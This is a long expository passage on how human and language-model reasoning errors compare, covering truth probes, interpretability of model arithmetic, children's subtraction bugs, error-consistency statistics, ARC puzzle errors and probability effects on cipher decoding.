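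Ying and colleagues found that shifting activity along directions specific to one subject increased the model's confidence in right answers relative to wrong ones, but shifting it along the general direction made performance slightly worse. So the direction that best meets the standard of uniformity may not meet the standard of use. They suggest that models may encode truth in general without relying on it to answer truthfully. But a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may push the activity to values that never normally occur and disrupt other processes.

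Interventions can also have different effects later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes one that, with no earlier conversation, made a model answer as if all questions were factual. After a conversation about chakras, it had the opposite effect. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, but a state whose effect reverses like this can hardly mean the same thing throughout.

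In dialogue, a probe may detect something closer to a model's commitment to an answer than to truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers, then applied it with the same weights after the user had spoken again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

These studies provide good evidence that models distinguish many true statements from false ones, and that some of the activity involved in doing so affects their judgments. None of the studies has yet identified a single state that meets all four standards to a high degree.

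### How a model adds two numbers

It is easier to test whether a model uses a particular state in a small computation, because we know what a correct computation would have to do. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced such computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from features, which are patterns of activity that people can often interpret, and worked out how the features influence one another. They then tested these findings by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

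When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, while the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95. Neither path would have been enough alone, but an estimate that places the sum between 88 and 97 leaves only one number that ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one with a given last digit, so the estimate only has to narrow the sum to a range of ten.

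The feature for 6 and 9 also became active in text without an explicit sum, such as when the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted last digit from 5 to 8. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the feature than a probe could provide, because the intervention changed the output exactly as the proposed computation implies.

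When asked how it had added the numbers, the model gave the school textbook explanation, which involves carrying the 1. It could have learned that explanation from text without using the method.

In "Arithmetic Without Algorithms", Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found an even more fragmented process in several open models. Many neurons, the small computing units inside a layer, each implemented a simple rule. For example, a neuron might activate when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, making all the numbers in that range more probable. The model's answer was the number with the most support overall.

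For example, a model might solve 226 − 68 using three rules. One supports numbers from 150 to 180, another supports numbers that end in 8, and the third supports numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and of these only 158, the correct answer, satisfies the third. To test whether the models relied on neurons that follow such rules, Nikankin and colleagues disabled the ones whose rules applied to a given problem. This reduced accuracy more than disabling the same number of other neurons.

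### How a model determines whether it knows a name

Lindsey and colleagues also studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replied that it had no record of him.

The researchers found that when the model acts as an assistant, features that lead it to say it cannot answer are active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal and allow an answer. When the researchers artificially activated these features for Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognize, the model consistently said that he played chess.

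The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the error to his familiar name, which suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the specific fact. When they weakened the "known answer" features, the model became more likely to decline.

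This counts against the claim that language models lack metacognition entirely, since the model has an internal signal that affects whether it answers. But the signal depends partly on how familiar the name is. People's feeling of knowing can also depend on familiarity. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) found that people who had often seen the numbers in an arithmetic problem were more likely to think they knew the answer, even if the problem now used a different operation.

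The researchers caution that their methods gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model may therefore handle other questions differently from those about addition and familiar names.

### Whether a bundle of heuristics is a shortcut

Arithmetic by many small rules may seem like a way of getting right answers without really adding. But a shortcut relies on a cue, and the last digits of two numbers are not a cue to the last digit of their sum, because they determine it:

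last digit of (a + b) = last digit of (last digit of a + last digit of b)

If the estimate of the sum is always close enough, combining it with the correct last digit gives the right answer to every problem in the range. The method is then as sound within that range as the repaired rule for primes was up to 120. The answer is also truth-sensitive there, since it changes from 95 to 96 when 36 becomes 37, but not when only the wording of the question changes. This is true however many separate rules the method uses.

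The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are harder to defend in this way. A rule that supports every number from 150 to 180 supports 30 wrong answers along with the right one. The method works only if enough other rules favour the right answer, which isn't guaranteed for every problem. When too few do, the model can get one sum wrong even though it gets similar sums right. Column addition works for every sum if applied correctly, though a person using it may lose concentration and make a mistake.

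Unlike column addition, a bundle of rules also works only over a limited range. Rules for sizes and remainders that cover three-digit numbers may be useless for twelve-digit ones, and they include no check for whether a problem falls outside their range. A model that adds this way can be truth-sensitive over a wide range without being responsive to truth as such.

A child who adds in columns also relies on memorised facts, namely the 100 sums of two single digits, so the contrast with people is not simply between heuristics and an algorithm. Her method is general because she applies the same sums at each column and carries where needed. A model can do something similar by writing out a long sum in its reasoning trace one column at a time, so that each step stays within the range its rules cover.

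## What errors can reveal about a reasoner

Anthropic's researchers needed full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku's network to trace how it adds. Outsiders don't have that access to most commercial models, and nobody has it to a human brain. But anyone can collect wrong answers from models and people, and a wrong answer often rules out more possible methods than a right one does.

Suppose two pupils both find that 83 − 29 is 54. One may have borrowed ten from the tens column, while the other counted up from 29 to 30, then to 80 and then to 83. If both had written 66, we would suspect that they shared a method. There is one right answer but dozens of wrong ones, so two people rarely reach the same wrong one by accident.

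Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. For two possible methods, A and B,

odds of A after the answer = odds of A before × P(answer | A) / P(answer | B)

where P(answer | A) is the probability that someone using method A would give that answer. Let A be taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which always gives 66. Let B be ordinary subtraction with occasional slips, and suppose it gives 66 once in 200 attempts. An answer of 66 then multiplies the odds of A by 200. For 78 − 25, both methods give 53 nearly every time, so that answer hardly changes the odds. A right answer is informative only if a rival method would have gone wrong. For example, an answer of 54 to the first sum would rule out A.

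### Faulty rules in children's subtraction

*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a computer system that tries to explain why a pupil makes a mistake instead of merely identifying it. The data came from 1,300 pupils and 20,000 test items. Brown and Burton called a systematic fault in a pupil's method a bug.

*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists dozens of subtraction bugs, nearly all of them small changes to the correct procedure. In 83 − 29, for example, a pupil should borrow because 3 is less than 9. A pupil with one of these bugs instead takes 3 from 9 and 2 from 8, and answers 66. The table gives four other bugs.

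| Rule the pupil follows | 78 − 25 | 83 − 29 | 62 − 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct procedure | 53 | 54 | 18 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column | 53 | 66 | 22 |
| Adds 10 to the top digit but takes nothing from the next column | 53 | 64 | 28 |
| Writes 0 in any column that needs a borrow | 53 | 60 | 20 |
| Changes the top digit to 10 instead of adding 10 to it | 53 | 51 | 16 |
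| When borrowing from a digit above a 2, takes away 2 instead of 1 | 53 | 44 | 18 |

On a test without borrowing, these pupils would all give the same answers as one who subtracts correctly, but each rule gives a different answer to 83 − 29.

Brown and VanLehn attributed a bug to a pupil only if it reproduced every digit of the pupil's answers on an entire test. They acknowledged that pupils also make slips, which follow no rule. They theorized that bugs arise when a pupil who has missed part of the procedure gets stuck and improvises. A pupil who never learned to borrow cannot continue at 3 − 9, so she might swap the digits or write 0. The theory is meant to produce the bugs that pupils have without producing absurd ones that no expert would expect.

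A teacher who looks only at whether answers are right can mistake a systematic error for carelessness. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic errors were random. When the digits in a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the units digit. He therefore wrote 3191 for 2975 + 1828. The sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, assumed the boy had trouble with word problems too.

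An answer produced by a bug can still depend on the facts. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 66 for 83 − 29 and 65 for 84 − 29. Her answer changes with the problem, but it falls by one when the correct answer rises from 54 to 55.

Many errors fit no known rule. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that diagnostic programs, including Brown and Burton's, failed on about half of the children they analysed. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, had similar success explaining wrong answers to ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids. For each one, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle, and the researchers kept the edited programs that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found at least one such program for 49.1%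 of people's wrong answers, after excluding trivial ones, and for about half of those from language models.

A program that fits one wrong answer is weaker evidence about a person's reasoning than a faulty rule that fits a whole test. LeGris and colleagues typically found two different programs for the same wrong grid, and they do not claim that a program describes how the person arrived at the rule. Subtraction errors can be ambiguous in the same way. The first two faulty rules in the table both give 65 for 83 − 28, so a teacher would need another problem to tell them apart.

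### Measuring whether two reasoners share errors

A researcher may not need to identify anyone's rule, only to find out whether two reasoners, such as a person and a model, go wrong on the same problems. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this error consistency with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

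Two reasoners agree on a problem if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, it is

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two reasoners each get 80 of 100 problems right. By chance, we would expect them to agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the problems. If they actually agree on 76 problems, then κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. In that case, both are wrong on 8 of the same problems, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

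| Errors shared, of 20 each | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 8 | 76% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

A κ of 0.25 is stronger evidence that two reasoners' errors are related when it comes from more problems. If the reasoners each miss 20 of 100 problems, a κ of 0.25 means they share 8 errors. Unrelated reasoners would share at least that many only about 2% of the time. If they each miss 5 of 25, the same κ means they share 2 errors, and unrelated reasoners would share at least that many about a quarter of the time.

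κ is also hard to interpret when the two accuracies differ. If one reasoner is right on 95 problems and the other on 80, κ cannot exceed 0.35, even if the better one errs only where the other does. A low value between an accurate model and less accurate people therefore doesn't show that they find different problems hard.

κ does not capture the form of an error. In two-digit subtraction, one pupil might always take the smaller digit from the larger, while another borrows without reducing the next column. Both make mistakes on exactly the sums that need a borrow, so their κ is 1. But for 83 − 29, the first writes 66 and the second writes 64. Comparing their wrong answers would reveal this difference. The comparison also needs a baseline, because on a test with five options, two people who guess wrongly at random will pick the same wrong option a quarter of the time.

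Two reasoners can also have a positive κ because some problems are harder than others. Suppose both get 50 easy problems right and independently miss 40% of 50 hard ones. Each scores 80%, and on average they share 8 errors, which gives the same κ of 0.25. The hard problems might be blurred photographs that are hard to identify by any method. A few mistakes in the answer key would also raise κ, since two reasoners who gave the true answer would both be marked wrong.

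### Competence and performance

Geirhos and colleagues hold that two reasoners who use the same strategy must make consistent errors, so a κ of zero shows that their strategies differ. That inference is valid only if the errors come from the strategy. Two accountants who add the same way, and err only when their attention lapses, will usually make mistakes in different places, so their κ will be close to zero.

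*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when asked to show that knowledge (performance). Someone who knows English grammar may still lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because her working memory is limited. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface. They may therefore drop toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they are ignorant of gravity.

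DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK partly because it received the word as tokens, not letters. A person who had only heard a foreign word might also miscount its letters, and we wouldn't conclude that she can't count. To test whether the model's error comes from tokenization or from an inability to count, an experimenter could give it the letters one by one and see whether the error disappears.

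Memory limits both people and models. Few people can multiply 47 by 86 in their heads, but many can do it on paper. It would be unfair to compare a person who has paper with a model that has to answer without a reasoning trace, or a person without paper with a model that has a long trace.

People also get tired, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the problems separately for each participant. If everyone sees the problems in the same order, they will make more errors towards the end, and their errors will look consistent for a reason unrelated to how they solve the problems.

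Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

- *Give machines human limits.* Small changes to a picture can make a network call a cat a dog, although people notice nothing. When researchers added a model of the human retina to the networks, the changes needed to fool them looked doglike to people too.
- *Give people machine limits.* Some networks label a pattern of bars and swirls a crossword puzzle. People would not describe it that way, but when they had to choose from the network's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance.
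- *Fit the task to each.* People recognise an object in a cropped picture down to a certain size and then suddenly fail, whereas networks seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops using people's responses. With crops chosen using the networks' responses, the networks also failed suddenly.

One could abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on some limit and crediting the system with hidden knowledge. Researchers can guard against this by removing the limit and testing again. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, but he still did not learn its grammar. Firestone also describes a visual task that required networks of the time to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million training examples, while people needed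 six. Firestone found no plausible difference in the test conditions that would explain this failure.

Another check is to repeat the question. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked people about everyday situations, such as what happens to soup on a table when someone turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but many people got it wrong. A second group tended to repeat their errors when asked the same questions again, and some defended them, a pattern that inattention would not produce.

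### Errors that may reflect real patterns

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network gets it wrong, often by changes too small for people to see. In "Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning" (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner questions whether such errors prove that the network never recognised the object. He raises the possibility that the network is detecting patterns that are useful for prediction but that people cannot perceive or interpret.

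Part of the evidence is an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, for instance by calling a dog a cat, and then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures looked like dogs labelled as cats. But a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs of cats and dogs far better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that accompany cats in ordinary photographs.

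Even so, the original answer is wrong, because the altered picture still shows a dog. The pattern may be only a cue, like the grass behind cows. Buckner leaves open whether the invisible patterns are worth studying in themselves or are artefacts of how networks process images. If some of them are part of what makes an answer right, as an early sign of disease that radiologists cannot see would be, a model could be correct where people mark it wrong.

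A test's answer key can also be too narrow. LeGris and colleagues found that 1.7% of the human errors they could reproduce came from programs that fitted every example in the puzzle but gave a different final grid. These solvers had found a rule that fitted the examples as well as the intended one.

We can easily judge a strange error harshly if we forget how often people err. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in research on language models. In one, researchers take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, overlooking other causes, such as the way they posed the task. In the other, they dismiss a successful method because it differs from the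 human one. Someone who denied that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 merely because it does not add in columns would show the second bias.

Human performance is the right standard for judging whether a model resembles people, but correct answers are the standard for judging whether it responds to the truth. A model can do better by one standard and worse by the other. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants answered correctly 71% of the time, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2, but these two models matched people's responses less closely than some weaker models did.

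### Two inferences that fail

Different errors do not prove that either reasoner is indifferent to truth. Suppose a short-sighted person and a long-sighted person each read 50 distant road signs and 50 menus held close. The first misreads 20 signs and the second misreads 20 menus. They share no errors, so κ is −0.25, the lowest possible value at 80% accuracy. Yet if the words changed, what each person reads would usually change too. When a model fails on problems that people find easy, its errors may likewise show only that it has different limits. To establish that it ignores the facts, researchers would need to change the facts and check whether its answers change.

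Similar errors don't prove a shared mechanism either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. Studdiford and Lupyan found that 46 language models made many of the same errors as people on their everyday questions, including the one about the soup. To investigate the cause, they disturbed the activity of neurons in the models. They found that neurons sensitive to a question's particular content did more to make the models' answers humanlike than neurons sensitive to its abstract structure. They conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching, but the evidence for people is indirect because nobody intervened in the participants' brains in the same way.

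Similar errors are also not evidence that either reasoner responds to the truth. A person and a model may both repeat the superstition about broken mirrors because each learned it from what other people said or wrote. Two clocks that both stopped at ten past four are always right or wrong together, so their κ is 1, even though neither reading depends on the time.

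## Human and machine errors on the same problems

Human and machine errors can differ in how often they occur, which problems they occur on, and what wrong answers result. They can be alike in one of these respects and different in another. For example, two pupils make the same kind of mistake on different problems if both subtract the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, but one does so only in the units column and the other only in the tens.

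Two recent studies gave the same problems to people and models, and their results seem to conflict on whether both fail on the same ones. LeGris and colleagues found that people and models tend to fail on different puzzles, though often in similar ways. Studdiford and Lupyan found that they tend to fail on the same everyday questions.

### Wrong answers to ARC puzzles

LeGris and colleagues used an existing collection of answers from more than 1,700 people to 800 ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also gave 400 of the puzzles to two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, with the second model's reasoning effort set to low, medium and high. Each of these four configurations tried every puzzle ten times.

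The analysis left out grids with only one or two wrong cells, which could be slips of the mouse, and grids that copied something on the screen. That left 6,261 distinct wrong grids from people and 4,166 from the models. Altered versions of the correct program reproduce about half of these grids. A search through more than 16 million single-line changes explained only about a quarter of people's errors, so the altered versions often differ from the correct program in several lines.

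The altered programs were usually simpler than the correct ones. In one puzzle, the solver has to work out which of eight rotations and reflections makes a framed pattern fit the cells around it. Two of the most common wrong answers match programs that always apply the same flip or half turn, which makes fourteen lines of the correct program unnecessary. The search could never lengthen a program, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers for comparison. On the 400 puzzles that the models also tried, the programs for people's errors were on average 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% for correct answers.

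In another puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. People who got it wrong most often coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Position is a misleading cue here, like the grass behind the cows. Choosing the wrong feature was the most common kind of human error, accounting for 45.2% of the errors the researchers could reproduce.

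LeGris and colleagues suggest that people settle for a good-enough rule instead of checking it against all the evidence. When a program fitted only some of the examples, it was more likely to fit the first ones than the last ones, as expected if people stopped checking early. But the researchers point out that designers may tend to put simpler examples first, which could also explain this pattern.

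This explanation covers only a minority of the errors. Of the human errors that the researchers could reproduce with a program, 20.9% matched programs that fitted some but not all of the examples, and over three quarters matched programs that fitted none. A person who looked at the examples is unlikely to have adopted a rule that contradicts all of them. Some of these people may have found the right rule but misapplied it to the new grid, and in other cases the program may not describe what the person did.

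The models showed the same tendencies to different degrees. The table covers the 56 puzzles on which people and all four configurations made errors, except for the share of puzzles solved, which is based on all 400. "Extra shortening" is the difference between programs for wrong answers and programs for correct ones.

| Configuration | Puzzles solved per attempt | Extra shortening (percentage points) | Errors from choosing the wrong feature |
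|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9 | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6 | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3 | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3 | 42.6% |

People solved 59.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt. The three GPT-OSS rows are especially informative because they test the same trained network at different levels of reasoning effort. With less reasoning, the model's errors matched simpler rules. At low effort, 20.2% of its errors matched programs that fitted some of the examples, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. The weaker configurations also made more errors that fell outside the researchers' categories.

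### How alike the wrong answers are

LeGris and colleagues tested whether human and machine errors differ in form by training three kinds of classifier to predict from an altered program whether a person or a model had given the wrong answer. The classifiers' only input was how many more or fewer times the altered program used each of 160 basic operations than the correct program did. The researchers measured success by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

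The classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for the two configurations that were more accurate than people, which is not reliably above chance. When these two configurations failed on a puzzle that people also failed, the classifiers could hardly distinguish the models' errors from human ones.

That isn't strong evidence that the errors are the same. The counts leave out the order of the operations and what each one was applied to, so two quite different programs can look alike. The test was also small, with 144 human errors on the shared puzzles and 112 to 221 from each configuration. Models from Google's Gemini family proposed the programs for both the human and the machine errors, so some of the resemblance could come from the way Gemini writes programs. When the researchers tested the whole procedure on artificial errors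 they had categorised themselves, it chose the right category about 76% of the time at best.

Even these coarse counts differed between people and models. Programs for model errors added an arithmetic operation, such as doubling a number, in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for human errors. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step, in about 12% of cases compared with 2% to 9% for models. This difference may reflect the task as much as the reasoning, since a person who knows the rule might easily forget such a step while filling in a grid by hand.

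### Which puzzles people and models fail

The clearest difference was in which puzzles people and the configurations found hard. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by how often people solved them and by how often each configuration did, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each configuration, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between one configuration and another.

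Three of the four configurations use the same model, which could explain the highest of these correlations. But the range also includes comparisons between GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, which come from different companies, and even the lowest value exceeds the highest correlation between a model and people. Estimating success rates from a limited number of attempts adds noise, which tends to lower correlations, so the true correlation with people may be somewhat higher than 0.34.

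People and models can fail on different puzzles even if both oversimplify. A reasoner falls back on a simple rule when it can't find the intended one, and which rules are hard to find depends on the reasoner. Someone who looks at a coloured grid may see at once that some cells form a cat, while a model that receives the grid as rows of numbers has to reconstruct the shape first.

In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) present 200 grid puzzles that seem to work this way. They based the puzzles on familiar things such as melting ice, rings threaded on a column and animals. In one, the solver has to recognise a cat and colour its eyes, ears and tail red. Students solved the puzzles reliably, while a range of language models did worse. As Chen and colleagues expected, models did better on the puzzles about shapes when they received pictures as well as numbers. Part of the gap between students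 and models therefore came from how the models received the puzzles, which is one of the limits on performance that Firestone warns about.

Chen and colleagues also built the test to suit people. When several rules fitted the examples, they counted as correct the one people would find most natural, so a model could lose marks for giving a rule that fitted just as well. Even so, only one of six participants solved a puzzle based on Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

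### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 two-choice questions about ordinary events and directions, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. Each of 142 people answered 55 questions, and 46 models answered all 433. The people were right 71% of the time, about as often as gemma-4-31b, the most accurate open model whose internal activity the researchers could examine.

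Irrelevant details strongly affected people's answers. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People were also about twice as likely to think that the table would get wet if an empty teapot was knocked over as they were if it was an empty jar. When asked whether something was still north of a person who had turned around, they were right more often if it was a city than if it was a painting.

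People's errors also depended on how the question was asked. They rarely made mistakes when working out where the soup was from the fact that it got colder, but many did when working out its temperature from where it was. Someone with a reliable idea of how stoves heat food should be able to answer both kinds of question.

Some of these errors may come from reasonable assumptions about the story. A reader told that there is stew and that Ali turns on the stove may assume that the stew is being heated, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous. But even if this explanation is right, people's answers would still depend on whether the story involved coffee or stew.

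The models were sensitive to many of the same details as people. Gemma-4-12b, a small model that was right only 61% of the time, matched people best. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the questions into 11 categories with two ways of asking each. Across these 22 groups, average human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how strongly the model favoured the right answer. Simple measures of how common the wording was could not account for the match between people and models on individual questions.

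### What makes the models resemble people

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models that cause the resemblance. They examined attention heads, the components of a network that carry information from one token to another, in three steps:

1. They changed a question in a way that altered the right answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and in a way that didn't, such as replacing a painting with a mountain.
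2. They copied each head's activity from the changed question into the original one and measured how much the answer shifted. A head is abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation has more effect, and content-sensitive if changing the object does.
3. They switched off the most sensitive heads of each kind and checked how well the model's answers still matched people's.

Switching off even a few content-sensitive heads greatly reduced the match with people, while switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads chosen at random. The researchers found the same pattern across the 15 models that matched people best, and conclude that these models resemble people because of pattern matching rather than abstract reasoning.

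Switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off the other kinds, which weakens this conclusion. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, so losing them could disrupt much of the later processing. A model that can no longer process the question properly will stop resembling people, whatever caused the resemblance. Switching off random heads from the same layers for comparison would help to separate these explanations.

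Studdiford and Lupyan's claim is about how people and models normally answer such questions. They do not deny that either can represent causes abstractly. The models did have abstraction-sensitive heads, and people who say that the stew gets warmer can usually see the mistake when someone points it out.

### How the two studies fit together

The studies' findings about where errors occur differ less than they appear to. The correlation of 0.89 is between averages over groups of questions, and averaging largely cancels out the peculiarities of individual questions. For 96 further questions that varied only irrelevant details, the correlation between gemma-4-12b and people was 0.40. That is not far above the 0.30 to 0.34 that LeGris and colleagues found for individual puzzles, though the two studies calculated their correlations differently.

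The studies also seem to disagree about whether more accurate models are more like people, but they compared different things. LeGris and colleagues compared the form of errors on puzzles that both people and models had failed, and found that the errors of the more accurate configurations were harder to tell from human ones. Studdiford and Lupyan compared which questions were hard for people and for models, and found that the most accurate models were less like people than some weaker ones. Each of their questions has only one wrong answer, so their study can't show differences in the form of errors.

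An accurate model will almost inevitably look less human on the second measure, because it correctly answers many questions that people get wrong. It could still make the same kind of mistake as a person when it fails.

DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of these models, also seems to have had difficulty with some of the same questions as people. It wrote longer reasoning traces for questions that people got wrong more often, even after the researchers controlled for the type of question and another model's answers. Its score alone would not have shown this resemblance, because a model can reason longer about a question and still get it right.

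The material may also matter. Models learn from what people write, so they could pick up the association between stew and stoves that misleads people, whereas few texts describe people's mistakes on coloured grids. This would explain why the locations of human and model errors agree better on everyday questions, but neither study tested this.

### Answers that depend on how probable they are

Some errors seem much less human. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that we can predict where language models will fail from what they were trained to do. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

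One such task is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". Decoding the message means moving every letter back the same number of places, whether or not the result makes sense. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including these.

| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy when probable or common | Accuracy when improbable or rare |
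|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | The message to encode | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, the most common shift on the internet. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

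Bayes' rule shows how a wrong answer's higher prior probability can outweigh a calculation that favours the right one. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common in English. If the model combines these ratios, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence. A perfect decoder would give the wrong sentence no support, so its prior probability would make no difference.

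The probability of a sentence is a cue to the correct decoding, because most messages make sense. GPT-4 responded partly to what usually follows in English, but also to the letters in the message. It decoded 13% of the improbable messages, which it could not have done just by guessing likely sentences.

McCoy and colleagues tested only models, so their experiments don't establish how much people differ from them. A careful person with pencil and paper would decode an odd sentence as reliably as an ordinary one. Someone in a hurry might decode a few letters and guess the rest, and so would also make more mistakes on odd sentences. But she would be less likely than a model to turn a remark about planning into one about the apocalypse.

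### Whether reasoning removes the effect

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on several of the same tasks. o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

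Task frequency had a much weaker effect than before. For example, o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letter of each word, although using the second letter is much rarer. But it used far more tokens for the rare version. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with the letter i, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at the rarer reverse order.

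They suggest two ways probability could still influence such a model. It might write probable text by mistake while reasoning, or it might prefer a line of reasoning because the conclusion seems more plausible. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence of the second. In it, DeepSeek-R1 successfully decoded a shift cipher but kept questioning its result because it "does not make sense in English". This is a sensible check if the message should be English, but here it counted against a correct answer. When the model had to encode a text, it got the intermediate steps right but still gave the wrong final answer.

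Word frequency can also affect how well newer models judge grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the words are common, rare or very rare. On one kind of passive sentence, the average accuracy of six models that answered yes or no fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with very rare ones. On causative sentences, it fell from 93.1% to 83.9%. But when the test compared the probabilities that seven models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, accuracy on causatives hardly changed, at 73.8% and 74.1%.

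The models may therefore have learned a grammatical rule but fail to apply it when asked directly. Some of the difficulty also comes from the words. Whether a verb can be passive depends on whether it takes an object, so a person who doesn't know a rare verb can't judge the sentence either. For this reason, *FreqBLiMP* warns against treating the whole effect as a loss of grammatical knowledge.

### Sentences and words that mislead people too

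In some studies of language, models make much the same errors as people. A garden-path sentence, such as "The chef hired last month worked overtime," leads readers to a wrong interpretation at first. Many readers initially think the chef did the hiring, and those who don't revise this will wrongly answer yes when asked whether the chef hired someone.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) describes a test that asks people and models such questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. It also cites two earlier studies of garden-path sentences. In one, models misunderstood one type much as people do. In the other, models struggled with a different type but made different mistakes from people. A model's errors can therefore resemble people's on one construction and not on another, even though both are hard for the same general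 reason.

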